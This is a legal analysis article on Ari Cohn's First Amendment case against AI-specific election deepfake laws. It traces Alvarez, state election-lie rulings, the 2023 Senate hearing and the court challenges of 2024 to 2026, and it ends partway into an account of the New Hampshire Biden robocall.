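# Ari Cohn's argument that creating and sharing AI-generated content is protected speech

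## The law on false speech before generative AI

Ari Cohn is an American lawyer who specializes in the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. He argues that people who make or share content with generative AI have the same constitutional protection as people who speak by any other means. He thinks this protection covers much false content too, and that when a falsehood does real harm, laws that apply regardless of the technology should usually deal with it. His argument rests on court decisions about lies told without AI.

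Cohn was Free Speech Counsel at TechFreedom, a nonprofit think tank on technology policy, when he presented the argument to a Senate committee in September 2023. He had earlier directed the Individual Rights Defense Program at the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech organization. He later returned to FIRE as lead counsel for tech policy, according to the Center for Assurance Research and Engineering's speaker biography, *Ari Cohn*. He has since rejoined TechFreedom, according to its undated newsletter *First Amendment Gumbo*. He also defends individuals against abusive defamation suits in private practice.

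### What the First Amendment covers

The First Amendment restrains the government. A statute, a prosecution or a public school's rule can violate it, but a private website that deletes a post usually does not, as the Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024) explains. The Supreme Court treats both creating speech and sharing it as speech. The amendment also limits compelled speech, a legal duty to say something the speaker would otherwise leave out.

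A few old categories of speech fall outside First Amendment protection. Cohn's 2023 Senate testimony, *AI and the Future of our Elections*, lists defamation, fraud, obscenity, incitement and true threats. The government can usually punish such speech, but legislators cannot move other speech into a category by renaming it. The Congressional Research Service's *False Speech and the First Amendment* cites the Supreme Court's 2003 warning that a state does not escape First Amendment review just by calling its case a fraud case.

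When a law restricts protected speech, a court chooses a test and then decides whether the law passes it. Much of the argument in a free speech case is over which test applies. Strict scrutiny, the hardest to pass, requires the law to serve a compelling interest, be narrowly tailored and use the least restrictive means. Judges usually apply it to content-based restrictions, meaning laws that apply to speech because of what is said, and the government rarely wins. Under intermediate scrutiny, the law's harm to speech must be proportionate to an important interest. The law need not be the least restrictive option, but it cannot burden much more speech than its purpose requires. Courts mostly use this test for advertising and for content-neutral rules, such as a limit on the volume of music in a park. Exacting scrutiny applies to election disclosure rules and requires the government to show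 a substantial relation between the disclosure and a sufficiently important interest.

### United States v. Alvarez

The leading case on lies is *United States v. Alvarez*, which the Supreme Court decided in June 2012. The Stolen Valor Act made it a federal crime to lie about having received a military decoration or medal, with up to a year in prison if the lie concerned the highest honors (SCOTUSblog, *Opinion analysis*). Prosecutors charged Xavier Alvarez under the Act for falsely telling a public meeting that he held the Congressional Medal of Honor (Willamette Law Online, *United States v. Alvarez*, 2012).

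The government asked the Court to treat false speech as one more unprotected category. Its best evidence was the number of laws that already punish lies, including those against fraud, perjury, false statements to officials, and posing as a government agent. Six justices thought these laws supported the opposite conclusion. Each guards against a particular harm, such as a victim's lost money or interference with the work of government, whereas the Stolen Valor Act required proof of nothing beyond the lie. The Court struck the Act down by six votes to three, but the six could not agree on a test, and no opinion had a majority.

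Justice Kennedy wrote for four of them, including Chief Justice Roberts, and applied strict scrutiny. He accepted that the government had a compelling interest in protecting the Medal of Honor, but he found no direct causal link between the harm and the ban. The government had no evidence that lies like Alvarez's lower the public's opinion of military awards, and Kennedy thought public contempt for such liars might even raise it, a remark that U.S. Courts' *Holding* reproduces. The government also had not shown why counterspeech, answering false speech with true speech instead of punishing it, would not be enough. Kennedy also worried about precedent, because the Act covered a lie told anywhere, to anyone, whether or not the liar stood to gain. If Congress could do that for medals, he saw nothing to stop it from listing other subjects on which lying would be a crime.

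(Kennedy called his test "exacting scrutiny", as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Supreme Court rules Stolen Valor Act unconstitutional* quotes him. He meant strict scrutiny, and the phrase has nothing to do with the disclosure test of the same name.)

Justice Breyer, with Justice Kagan, would have used intermediate scrutiny. Because it is easy to verify whether someone holds a medal, a ban on lying about it carries less risk of silencing valuable speech than a ban on false claims about subjects such as religion or history. But the Act failed even this milder test because it applied in settings such as the family dinner table, where a boast about a medal is unlikely to hurt anyone. Breyer and Kagan suggested that a narrower statute might stand. Congress followed that suggestion, and a year later President Obama signed a replacement that covers only fraudulent claims made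 to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Alvarez*.

The three dissenters, led by Justice Alito, thought lies about medals deserved no protection. Even they accepted that the Constitution sometimes protects a false statement, when banning it would deter people from saying things that are true or otherwise protected.

*Alvarez* established that speech does not lose protection just because it is false, but it left open which test a law against lying has to pass. Under *Marks v. United States* (1977), the narrowest ground that supports the result of a split decision may count as the Court's holding. Breyer's opinion would then control, and a carefully limited ban on easily verifiable lies would have a fair chance of surviving. The decision also left the role of intent somewhat unclear. According to the Knight First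 Amendment Institute's *Rereading Alvarez*, the opinions strongly suggest that government may regulate a lie only when the speaker told it intentionally or recklessly. Breyer also wrote that political lies are more likely to change what people do, but that prosecuting them is especially dangerous because the prosecution could itself swing an election.

### Laws against election lies

Lower courts soon had to apply these principles to state laws on campaign falsehoods. The three best-known rulings, all of which Cohn later relied on against AI bills, concern false statements about candidates or issues. False statements about when, where or how to vote are a separate matter. The Supreme Court said in 2018 that it did not doubt a state's power to prohibit messages meant to mislead voters about voting procedure.

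Minnesota law made it a gross misdemeanor to put out paid political advertising or campaign material containing a false claim about the effect of a ballot question, if the speaker knew the claim was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Two grassroots groups that opposed school-funding measures challenged the law. The trial judge accepted the *Marks* argument for intermediate scrutiny but upheld the law under strict scrutiny anyway. The federal appeals court for the region reversed in *281 Care Committee, et al v. Ross Arneson, et al* (2014). Judge Beam wrote that strict scrutiny applied because of a long line of older decisions on political speech, and that *Alvarez* was not decisive because a lie about a medal is not political speech. Stewart and Littau's *The Right to Lie with AI?* traces the strong protection for false political speech to *Alvarez*. That is partly right, since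 Beam relied on *Alvarez* to establish that a knowing lie is not automatically unprotected, but he took the strict scrutiny test from the older cases.

Minnesota's main problem was a lack of evidence. Its lawyers said common sense was enough to show that false advertising misleads voters and can change election results, which Beam called conjecture. He was also troubled that anyone could file a complaint, which let campaigns use the law against each other. Supporters of a $25.6 million school bond once complained about seventeen statements in their opponents' literature. An administrative judge threw out fourteen at the start, and a panel dismissed the other three after a month-long hearing process. Ohio had a similar system, and its own attorney general had told the Supreme Court that between 2001 and 2010 the state's commission found violations in 90 cases and dismissed 420, including 260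 that lacked even probable cause. Beam took the Ohio figures as a sign of how easily such a law can be abused, though not as proof about Minnesota.

Beam found the law both too narrow and too broad. A newspaper could print a falsehood in an editorial without risk, while a campaign group that paid to print the same falsehood could face prosecution. He also found that counterspeech was a less restrictive remedy. The state objected that counterspeech cannot work against a message aimed at voters in the last days of a campaign. Beam replied that if counterspeech could not cure the problem in time, neither could the statute. His reply is a good answer to a slow complaints process but a weaker one to a law with a fast remedy, which he was not considering.

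Two years later, in 2016, another federal appeals court struck down Ohio's own statute. The case began in 2010, when a congressman, Steven Driehaus, complained to the state's elections commission about an anti-abortion group, Susan B. Anthony List. The group had accused him of voting for taxpayer-funded abortion because he voted for the Affordable Care Act. A panel found probable cause that the group had broken the law, which carried up to six months in prison or a $5,000 fine for a first conviction. Driehaus lost the election and withdrew his complaint, but the group continued its lawsuit and won. In *Susan B. Anthony List, et al. v. Driehaus, et al*, Chief Judge Cole (2016) first held that *Alvarez* had invalidated his own court's 1991 ruling, which had upheld Ohio's law on the ground that knowing falsehoods have no protection.

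Cole, unlike Beam, accepted outright that the state had a compelling interest in honest elections, but he found that the law was not narrowly tailored and listed five defects. Proceedings could continue past election day, too late for a finding to protect the vote. The commission had no way to screen out frivolous complaints before a hearing. The law covered trivial falsehoods, so a lie about a candidate's shoe size was as punishable as one about a vote on health care. It applied to commercial intermediaries as well as to the speakers themselves, and in other respects it covered both too much and too little. A legislature could fix several of these defects by changing the law's wording or procedures, but the revised law would still have to pass strict scrutiny.

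In *Commonwealth v. Lucas* (2015), the highest court of Massachusetts considered a state law that made certain false statements about candidates or ballot questions a crime. Melissa Lucas was charged under it after her political action committee published brochures criticizing a candidate. The state tried to avoid strict scrutiny by arguing that the law reached only fraud and defamation. As Cohn recounts, the court compared the law's text with the elements of each and found that it matched neither. Fraud requires that someone relied on the false statement and lost something by it, and the law required neither. Defamation requires injury to reputation, but the law covered statements about ballot questions, which have no reputation, and even a candidate's false praise of himself. The court then found the law unnecessary because counterspeech was already a remedy. The decision (Cordy, 2015)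 rested on article 16 of the state's Declaration of Rights. Courts elsewhere can borrow the reasoning, but the ruling binds nobody outside Massachusetts.

### Defamation, fraud and false light

The Massachusetts court's comparison works because the recognized claims against harmful falsehood are made of parts, each of which a plaintiff has to prove.

Defamation is a false statement of fact about an identifiable person that injures that person's reputation. The speaker must have been legally at fault and have communicated the statement to someone other than the victim. A private individual generally has to prove at least negligence. A public official or public figure has to prove actual malice, which means that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, not that the speaker acted out of spite. The Supreme Court set that rule for officials in *New York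 Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964) and later extended it to public figures. Minnesota's election law required nearly the same state of mind, but Beam held that this did not make the law constitutional. Anyone could still file a complaint against an honest speaker, and the fear of that was enough to discourage protected speech.

Fraud is a knowing and material falsehood that harms a victim who relies on it. False light is a privacy claim for publicly portraying a person in a false and highly offensive way. In the usual version, the defendant must have known the portrayal was false or been reckless about its truth. The portrayal must also have been widely publicized, whereas defamation requires only one listener. The victim need not show a damaged reputation. Only some states recognize the claim, and the highest courts of Texas and Florida have rejected it.

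Suppose someone makes a deepfake video of a shopkeeper. A deepfake is a realistic image, audio clip or video, made or altered with AI, that shows something that did not happen. None of the three claims depends on the software used to make the video.

If the video shows the shopkeeper confessing to theft and the maker posts it online, the shopkeeper has a strong defamation claim, since courts commonly presume that a false accusation of serious crime does damage. He could easily prove that the maker was at fault, but he probably could not prove fault against a neighbor who believed the video was real and shared it. If he is running for mayor, he would have to prove actual malice, which an honest neighbor does not have. The claim also fails if the video is so absurd that no reasonable viewer would take it as fact.

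If the same person uses a fake video of the shopkeeper approving a transfer to get money out of the shopkeeper's bank, that is fraud against the bank. To win a civil claim, the bank must show that it relied on the video. The claim fails if the clerk recognized the fake and paid nothing, or paid because of a forged signature without watching the video. The shopkeeper's own fraud claim is even harder to win, even if the money left his account, because he never believed anything false. Criminal prosecution is easier because the federal bank fraud statute covers attempts.

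The video of the shopkeeper at a rally he never attended is the difficult case. Most people see nothing shameful in attending a lawful rally, so a defamation claim would probably fail for lack of harm to his reputation, unless the rally was for something like a neo-Nazi group. False light fits better, but a jury would have to find the portrayal highly offensive to a reasonable person, and an ordinary party rally may not qualify, however much the shopkeeper dislikes the party. He could not bring that claim in Texas or Florida. A legislature that wanted to punish the video anyway would have to defend banning a lie that did no financial or reputational harm, and the government lost that argument in *Alvarez*.

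## 2023, Cohn's case to the Senate against AI-specific election laws

Cohn presented these precedents to the Senate Rules Committee on September 27, 2023, at a hearing on AI and elections. Two weeks earlier, the committee's chair, Senator Amy Klobuchar, had introduced S. 2770, the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, which would have banned deceptive AI-generated media of candidates for federal office. In much of his written testimony, Cohn applied the constitutional tests to that bill one at a time. He gave the Senate a second statement on November 8.

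Cohn argued that speech made with AI's help is still speech, and that AI has changed the extent of an old problem but not its nature. He gave three examples of campaign edits that needed no AI. In 2012, Mitt Romney's campaign cut a passage about infrastructure from a speech by President Obama, so that "you didn't build that" sounded like an insult to business owners. In 2020, Joe Biden's campaign removed more than a dozen sentences from a Trump rally speech, which made Trump appear to call COVID-19 a hoax. The same year, Representative Steve Scalise released a video of an activist questioning Biden about redirecting funding, with the words "for police" taken from elsewhere in the conversation and added to the end of the question.

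The claim that AI speech is speech determines which legal tests apply, and it would hold however dangerous the technology became. Whether AI differs from earlier technology only in degree is a question of fact that matters later, when a court asks if a law is needed.

### Voting procedure and political debate

Cohn separated falsehoods about voting procedure from falsehoods about candidates or issues, which he called "electoral substance". He thought the government had wide latitude to regulate lies about voting procedure. Courts had recently allowed a prosecution over social media posts meant to convince people they could vote by text message. They had also allowed cases over robocalls telling people in Black neighborhoods that police and debt collectors would use mail-in voters' personal information. Judges applied intermediate scrutiny in those cases because the facts were easy to verify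 and the laws posed little risk to political argument. For falsehoods about candidates or issues, Cohn relied on the Minnesota, Ohio and Massachusetts rulings and expected strict scrutiny. He believed voters have the right and the duty to judge such claims for themselves.

This division removes part of the apparent disagreement at the hearing. Maya Wiley, who heads a coalition of more than 240 civil rights groups, warned that AI would increase the volume and speed of disinformation aimed at communities of color. In *Testimony of Maya Wiley* (2023), she cited the Senate Intelligence Committee's finding that Russian operatives targeted African Americans more than any other group in 2016. She was partly concerned about false information on where and how to vote, and Cohn agreed that the government's interest is strongest there.

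In September Cohn thought existing statutes already covered lies about voting procedure, whatever technology the liar used, but in November he urged Congress to pass a technology-neutral ban on them. The hearing had provided a reason for such a ban. Senator Jeff Merkley asked whether it would break election law to send voters a fake Barack Obama voice telling them to vote on the wrong day. Minnesota's secretary of state, Steve Simon, could say only that it would arguably be illegal, perhaps under some other kind of law. Simon also remembered a paper leaflet from some twenty years before that told people to vote on Tuesday or Wednesday depending on their surname, which a technology-neutral ban would cover too.

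Cohn's distinction between voting procedure and political debate is hard to apply to some claims. A false report that a county's drop boxes are closed is plainly about procedure. A false claim that officials threw away ballots at the last election is also about the voting process, but it is a political accusation too, and banning it would raise all the dangers Cohn sees in policing debate.

### What S. 2770 would have banned

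The bill barred any person or organization from knowingly distributing "materially deceptive" AI-generated audio or visual media of a federal candidate in order to influence an election or raise money. The ban covered only media that looked or sounded authentic and gave a reasonable person either a fundamentally different impression from the unaltered original or a false belief that someone had said or done what it showed. Parody and satire were exempt, as were news outlets that disclosed doubts about authenticity. A candidate shown in the media could sue for damages and for an order stopping its distribution.

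A law that covered only fraud and defamation would avoid most of the First Amendment problem. Cohn accepted that some deepfakes would be fraud, such as a fake candidate asking for donations, but the bill did not require anyone to rely on the fake or lose anything by it. It also did not require harm to anyone's reputation. Instead, it declared every violation to be defamation per se, a category that state law reserves for statements so damaging that courts presume the injury. Cohn doubted that Congress could add to state defamation law in this way. He gave the example of a supporter who circulates a deepfake that makes a candidate look better than he is. The bill would treat the candidate as defamed even though the deepfake had improved his reputation.

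The example is a good objection to the word "defamation", but it does not show that flattering fakes are harmless. An invented video of a candidate rescuing a child from a flood could win votes by deceit. Trevor Potter, a former Republican chairman of the Federal Election Commission (FEC), wanted the law to cover such fakes. Existing law bars federal candidates and their agents from posing as another candidate or party on a matter that damages that candidate or party. Potter (2023), in *Statement of Trevor Potter*, asked Congress to extend the rule to everyone and drop the requirement of damage. He also argued that nobody has a First Amendment right to defraud voters intentionally, and Klobuchar noted that the Supreme Court had recently said the First Amendment does not shield fraud. Cohn replied that fraud requires reliance and damages, and that a law which presumes both is no longer a fraud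 law. He was right about the precedents, but Potter's point is better understood as an argument that the government has a compelling interest, which a court would weigh within strict scrutiny.

Supporters of the bill had one argument for a milder test than strict scrutiny. Justice Breyer would apply intermediate scrutiny to easily verifiable lies, and whether a candidate spoke certain words looks easy to verify. Cohn answered that the case for regulation assumes deepfakes are hard to detect, which makes them hard to verify. This reply is weak because records can expose a lie that nobody could detect by looking, such as a false claim to have won a medal. A candidate can often prove that a speech never took place, though a fake private conversation is harder to disprove. Cohn also argued that the bill's definition covered valuable political speech as well, which is a better reason to expect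 strict scrutiny.

### Necessity and breadth

Under strict scrutiny, the government must first show evidence of an actual problem. Cohn said deepfakes had played no meaningful role in the 2020 election. He called predictions based on wider access to the technology conjecture, the same flaw that led a court to strike down Minnesota's law. He also thought polarized voters were unlikely to abandon their candidate over a hostile video.

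Merkley objected that in a 2020 study 85 percent of viewers found deepfakes credible. Cohn cited a 2021 study in which viewers were no more likely to be moved by a deepfake of Senator Elizabeth Warren than by other manipulated media. Wiley added RAND research in which roughly a third to a half of more than 2,500 people thought a deepfake was accurate. These findings are compatible, since people can believe a deepfake and be just as ready to believe a clip doctored by hand. Cohn's evidence counts against the idea that AI fakes are especially persuasive, but it doesn't show how much harm they might do in large numbers, even if each is no more persuasive than other fakes.

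Cohn's main objection to the bill's breadth was that it would ban true messages. TechFreedom's *S. 2770, The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2024), a letter to the committee that five other organizations also signed, illustrates this with an advertisement from North Carolina. The letter names Cohn as its contact, but he did not sign it in his own name. In May 2022 a congressional candidate, Bo Hines, demanded that media outlets stop airing an opponent's ad in which a deepfake of him said he was "a lot more liberal on certain social issues." The words were his own, quoted in a 2017 article. The signatories say S. 2770 would have banned the ad anyway because the video was artificial. That reading is plausible but not certain, because the bill covered depictions of speech that a person "did not actually exhibit", and the ad's makers could have argued that Hines did say it, though not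 on camera.

At the hearing, Klobuchar raised AI-generated images of Donald Trump hugging Dr. Anthony Fauci. Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign circulated them in 2023, when many Republican voters blamed Fauci for pandemic restrictions. The images are harder to defend than the Hines ad because the hug never happened, while Hines had at least spoken his words. The campaign could still say that the images expressed an opinion about how closely Trump had worked with Fauci, as a cartoon of the two men arm in arm would. But unlike a cartoon, the images could be mistaken for news photographs, and a voter who took them as real would have been misled.

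Cohn's examples of edits that express an opinion were older ones made without AI. Romney's campaign and Scalise's office both defended their edits as fair accounts of what Obama and Biden believed. If they had used AI, the bill would apparently have let a court punish them for what was essentially a political argument.

The bill also did not limit its ban by audience size or time. It would have banned a deepfake sent to a few relatives as well as one broadcast to millions, and the ban would have applied from the day a candidate entered the race. Courts had faulted earlier laws on both grounds. The bill required intent to influence an election, which would have excused some private jokes, but not a video a woman sent her brother to change his vote.

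Cohn was less convincing about the bill's wording. He told Senator Deb Fischer, the committee's senior Republican, that a "reasonable person" test is a poor fit for political speech because education and digital literacy affect what a viewer will believe. But courts already ask what a reasonable viewer would understand when politicians sue for defamation. Simon thought they could handle a materiality test here too.

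### Manual edits, foreign actors and counterspeech

Cohn argued that the bill covered too little as well as too much. It did not cover misleading edits made by hand, which campaigns have used for much longer and which can do the same damage. A court may take such a gap as a sign that the law does not serve its stated purpose. Congress could close the gap by banning all deceptive editing, but the law would then cover the Romney and Biden ads, which would make the problem of breadth worse. Cohn's objections therefore leave legislators few options, and the most promising is a ban limited to a small class of fabrications, regardless of how they were made.

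He also said foreign actors would remain free to spread the worst deepfakes, and that Americans might be less wary of them if they believed they were banned. Every domestic law has limited reach abroad, as Cohn partly acknowledged. There was no more evidence for his prediction about complacent voters than for the predictions he criticized the bill's supporters for making.

Cohn preferred counterspeech as a remedy. He told the committee that others had promptly identified, and even ridiculed, the few unlabeled AI fakes of the current campaign. The study he cited also found that digital literacy and political knowledge helped people spot deepfakes, and he suggested that Congress support both. Potter and Wiley gave less encouraging examples. Weeks before Chicago's mayoral election, an anonymous account posted a deepfake of the candidate Paul Vallas appearing to say that in his day nobody minded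 if a policeman killed 17 or 18 people. Thousands watched it before it came down. Wiley described an AI-generated video of Biden announcing a military draft for Ukraine. Its first publisher acknowledged that it was fake, but others removed that context, and a misleading tweet about it drew more than 8 million views.

Cohn's last objection to the bill drew on the kind of case he handles in private practice. He wrote that no technology could reliably detect whether a piece of media was AI-made, so a candidate could sue over almost any unwelcome video. A defendant who won a damages suit might recover legal fees from an abusive plaintiff, but the bill had no such provision for suits seeking only to stop distribution. A candidate could file many of those suits and leave critics to pay for their own defense. This is a serious practical risk, but it is hard to reconcile with his confidence that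 people quickly expose deepfakes. Both claims can be true only if quick exposure happens mainly to famous fakes, which reporters and rival campaigns examine, while an obscure critic with a real video has to prove in court that it is real.

### Labels under S. 1596

A second bill, the Require the Exposure of AI-Led Political Advertisements Act, would have required a label on paid online ads with any image or video produced "in whole or in part" by generative AI. A label is compelled speech but does not stop anyone from speaking, so Cohn applied exacting scrutiny. The Supreme Court has accepted rules requiring disclosure of who gave money to a campaign or who paid for an ad, but Cohn thought voters would learn no more from knowing that an ad used AI than from knowing the brand of camera. Color correction, noise reduction and captioning all use AI, so nearly every ad would carry the label, and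 voters would learn to ignore it. Deceptive ads would benefit because they would carry the same label as honest ones.

Potter answered that voters need to know who is speaking, and that a fake speaker defeats this more completely than a hidden sponsor does. That gives the government a stronger interest than Cohn allowed, but it only justifies labeling ads that fabricate a person's words or actions, not ads with color correction. Google had already announced a narrower rule for political ads, limited to synthetic content that inauthentically depicts realistic people or events. Cohn did not rule out a label requirement if Congress made it much narrower. Klobuchar told him she had found his comments on this interesting, and at the end of the hearing she said the most eye-opening part had been the question of what disclaimers should cover.

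### Is it only a difference in degree?

Potter agreed that campaigns distorted reality before AI, and that an impersonator or a Photoshop user could do some of the same things. He still called AI an "unprecedented game changer" because it makes realistic fabrication easy and cheap. At the hearing, he considered the Romney and Biden ads among Cohn's examples protected, however misleading, because Obama and Trump had really spoken the words in them. But he would ban making people appear to say things they never said.

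Some cases don't fall clearly on one side of that line. Every word in the Scalise video came from the activist's own computerized voice, but he never asked that question. Hines did say what the artificial Hines said. The distinction still matters for Cohn's preferred remedy. A candidate can answer a misleading cut by playing the full speech, so that anyone can compare the two. A wholly invented scene has no original to play, so the candidate can only deny it, and Potter doubted that a denial would outweigh what voters believed they had seen.

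Cohn's point about cost has a similar limit. He was right that free software lets anyone splice a recording, but a voice generator lets a person write the script first instead of having to find a recording that contains usable words.

Neither side offered much evidence on scale. Neil Chilson, a researcher at Utah State University who testified alongside Cohn, said that misinformation campaigns struggle to distribute content, not to make it, so cheaper content would change little. That is a fair answer to fears about a single viral video, but a weaker one to Potter's worry about ads that AI tailors to each small group of voters, which other voters never see and so cannot rebut.

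The "difference in degree" argument refutes the idea that AI speech needs its own constitutional rules, but not the case for a narrow ban. Courts applying strict scrutiny consider how serious a harm is and whether a milder remedy would work, and both are questions of degree. Senator Mark Warner made a related point when he noted that societies prohibit chemical weapons while tolerating other weapons of war.

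Senator Jon Ossoff asked Cohn about an ad that knowingly and realistically shows a candidate saying things she never said, in order to mislead the public. Cohn agreed in principle that the government could regulate some deception of this kind, provided the law depended on the nature of the speech and not on the technology, but he did not know how to write a law that would survive strict scrutiny. His written testimony allows that a restriction limited to the last days before an election might have a better chance, since there may be no time to answer a lie. He thought the period when a lie can't be answered in time was probably getting shorter, because a correction can go viral as fast as a falsehood.

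Klobuchar had opened the questioning by asking all five witnesses whether AI posed a risk to elections and whether voters needed guardrails, and all five nodded. She cited their agreement about the risk when she asked the Senate to pass S. 2770 by unanimous consent on July 31, 2024. Klobuchar (2024), in *Unanimous Consent Request*, called the bill narrowly tailored and said it was for "the worst of the worst". Fischer objected that it was overbroad and vague, and one objection was enough to block it. By Klobuchar's count, 18 states had already passed their own laws.

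## 2024 to 2026, election deepfake laws in court and existing remedies in use

The main test of Cohn's predictions came in California. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who comments on politics as "Mr Reagan", posted a mock campaign ad in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice said things she had never said. He labeled it a parody. Elon Musk then shared it without the label on his social network, X. Governor Gavin Newsom found Musk's post misleading, as Kohls's lawyers recount in the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024). In September Newsom signed two laws on election deepfakes, and Kohls sued the same day. AB 2839 applied mainly to people who post election deepfakes, and AB 2655 applied to large online platforms.

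### Kohls v. Bonta

AB 2839 banned realistic fake audio or video of a candidate that was reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. It also covered fakes of election officials, ballots and voting machines that were likely to undermine confidence in a result. Anyone who received such a fake could sue for damages. The law allowed satire of this kind only if it carried a label disclosing the manipulation.

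Judge John Mendez provisionally blocked the law in October 2024 and made the block permanent in August 2025, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025). He applied strict scrutiny to the ban, as Cohn had predicted for laws of this kind, but California had agreed that this was the right test. The case therefore does little to show whether Justice Breyer's milder test could apply to a deepfake that is easy to disprove.

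California compared AB 2839 to defamation and fraud law, and Mendez rejected the comparison for much the same reasons Cohn had given against S. 2770. The law did not require that anyone rely on the fake or suffer an injury. Mendez was most troubled by how many people could sue, since defamation law allows only the person harmed to sue.

Cohn had objected that S. 2770 treated even flattering fakes as defamation. AB 2839 punished only fakes that hurt a candidate, and Mendez counted that against it as viewpoint discrimination. Legislators can't call a ban on both flattering and damaging fakes a defamation law, but banning only the damaging ones favors one viewpoint. They could require the same proof of injury as defamation law, but the new law would then add little to it.

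Mendez disagreed with Cohn about the evidence. Cohn had expected such laws to fail at the first step because nobody had shown a real problem. Mendez found that political deepfakes put elections at risk and that California had a compelling interest in regulating them. He relied on research from the state's expert and on the legislature's examples, including a fake Biden robocall in New Hampshire.

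The law failed because California had less restrictive options. Mendez pointed to existing claims for defamation, invasion of privacy and copyright infringement. He also suggested that a narrower law could cover only false statements about the time, place or manner of voting, which is close to the distinction Cohn drew in 2023. The state's expert said that deepfakes spread too fast for governments to counter with speech of their own. The plaintiffs' expert replied that Community Notes, a system through which X's users add corrections to posts, and Grok, the chatbot built into X, were already countering them. California had the burden of proof and did not meet it, so the ruling does not establish that corrections work.

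Mendez also found the law too vague. A fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might please her supporters and anger everyone else, so nobody could say in advance whether it would harm her prospects. At the hearing, California's lawyer would not say whether the law covered the Harris video.

Mendez applied a stricter test to labels than Cohn, who had assessed the federal label bill under exacting scrutiny. Mendez held that a label on satire is compelled speech and must pass strict scrutiny. The required text was so large that it would often have filled the screen, and he thought a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke". His 2024 injunction left one disclosure rule in place, for audio-only media, but he struck that down too in 2025. That rule applied to candidates who fake their own voices, and California could not explain why they needed a label more than other people did.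 The final order protects only the named plaintiffs, and a trial judge's reasoning does not bind other courts.

AB 2655 required platforms with more than a million California users to remove reported election deepfakes. Mendez ruled against it on a different ground, holding that it conflicted with Section 230, a federal statute that generally shields websites from liability for what their users post. He said he did not need to rule on the First Amendment, according to Courthouse News. The ruling covers only X and Rumble, a video platform, and would not stop Congress from passing the same rule.

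California appealed. Cohn, then at FIRE, signed the *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026), which defends the Section 230 ruling and adds the First Amendment arguments that Mendez had not reached. The brief says AB 2655 would remove true messages, such as a 2026 attack ad in which a deepfake of the Senate candidate James Talarico delivered his own written words. It says the law would also cover a private message, or a neighbor's post about a property line, if a fake in it might hurt a candidate's reputation. Finally, it objects that a ban starting 120 days before an election is too long because candidates have months to answer an early fake.

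### Hawaii, Montana and Minnesota

A second federal court ruled on the merits in January 2026. Hawaii had made it a crime to recklessly distribute deceptive media that risked harming a candidate or changing how people vote, unless the media carried a disclaimer. Judge Shanlyn Park permanently barred enforcement of the law after finding that it discriminated by content and speaker (The Washington Times, 2026). Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, welcomed the ruling as a victory for satire.

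Montana's law requires disclaimers on negative political ads that contain AI-generated content. In September 2026, Judge Susan Watters stopped the state from enforcing it against a former legislator and a political committee that wanted to run such ads in that autumn's races (Lutey, 2026, *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*). She thought the law probably violated the First Amendment, but this early assessment could change by the end of the case.

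Minnesota's law has survived so far for reasons unrelated to its constitutionality. The law makes it a crime to spread a realistic deepfake shortly before an election, without the depicted person's consent, in order to hurt a candidate or influence the result. A candidate who breaks it can lose the office. Kohls also challenged this law, along with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had reposted Musk's unlabeled copy of the Harris video. The federal appeals court ruled against both in February 2026, in an opinion excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026). Kohls lacked standing, meaning an injury that would entitle him to sue, because a video labeled as parody isn't a deepfake under Minnesota's definition. Franson had standing, but she had voted for the law and waited sixteen months to sue.

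X filed its own challenge. The trial judge held that the company lacked standing to raise Section 230 because it had not shown that it shares deepfakes to influence elections, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. X amended its complaint, and in September 2026 the state asked the judge to dismiss the amended version too, Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law* reported. Kohls and Franson's case is on hold for possible coordination with X's.

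Minnesota submitted declarations from two experts who said that counterspeech cannot keep up with deepfakes. One of them had used ChatGPT and cited an article that ChatGPT had made up. The judge excluded that expert's declaration.

In 2024, Arizona took a narrower approach that other states could copy. One of its laws lets a candidate ask a court to declare that a recording is a digital impersonation, and in most election cases that declaration is the only remedy. This would help a candidate who has no original recording to rebut it with, since a court's finding is more credible than the candidate's own denial. The law should also discourage less speech than California's, since the person who posted the fake usually does not face damages. But a critic with a genuine recording might still have to defend it in court during a campaign.

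### Evidence from the elections

The brief Cohn signed says that no evidence suggests deepfakes have had a meaningful effect on American elections. It cites Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), which examined cases from elections around the world. Kapoor and Narayanan found no intent to deceive in half of the cases. Some campaigns, for example, had used AI to translate a candidate's speech. They thought the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. This supports Cohn's view that AI has changed the problem only in degree, but the study used cases that journalists had noticed and collected, so fakes passed around in private groups would be missing.

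The Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, also found no proof that AI content had changed the result of the 2024 presidential election. But its researchers said they could not be sure, because there was too little data on how such content affects voters. A shift of half a percentage point could decide a close race but would be nearly impossible to trace to one video.

Cohn's claim that harm was unproven has held up, but nobody has the evidence needed to support the larger claim that deepfakes do no harm to elections. Mendez accepted a risk of harm as enough for a compelling interest, while the brief would require the government to prove an existing problem and a direct causal link. If other judges adopt the stricter standard, a state might have to wait for a deepfake to swing an election before it could act, and even then it would struggle to prove that the deepfake caused the result.

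More examples appeared in the 2026 midterms, including the Talarico ad and the ads at issue in Montana. They show that campaigns and political committees now want to use deepfakes openly, but not how many votes the ads changed.

### The Biden robocall and the vote-by-text case

Cohn's argument for relying on older laws depends on whether those laws work. In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice urged Democrats to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording.

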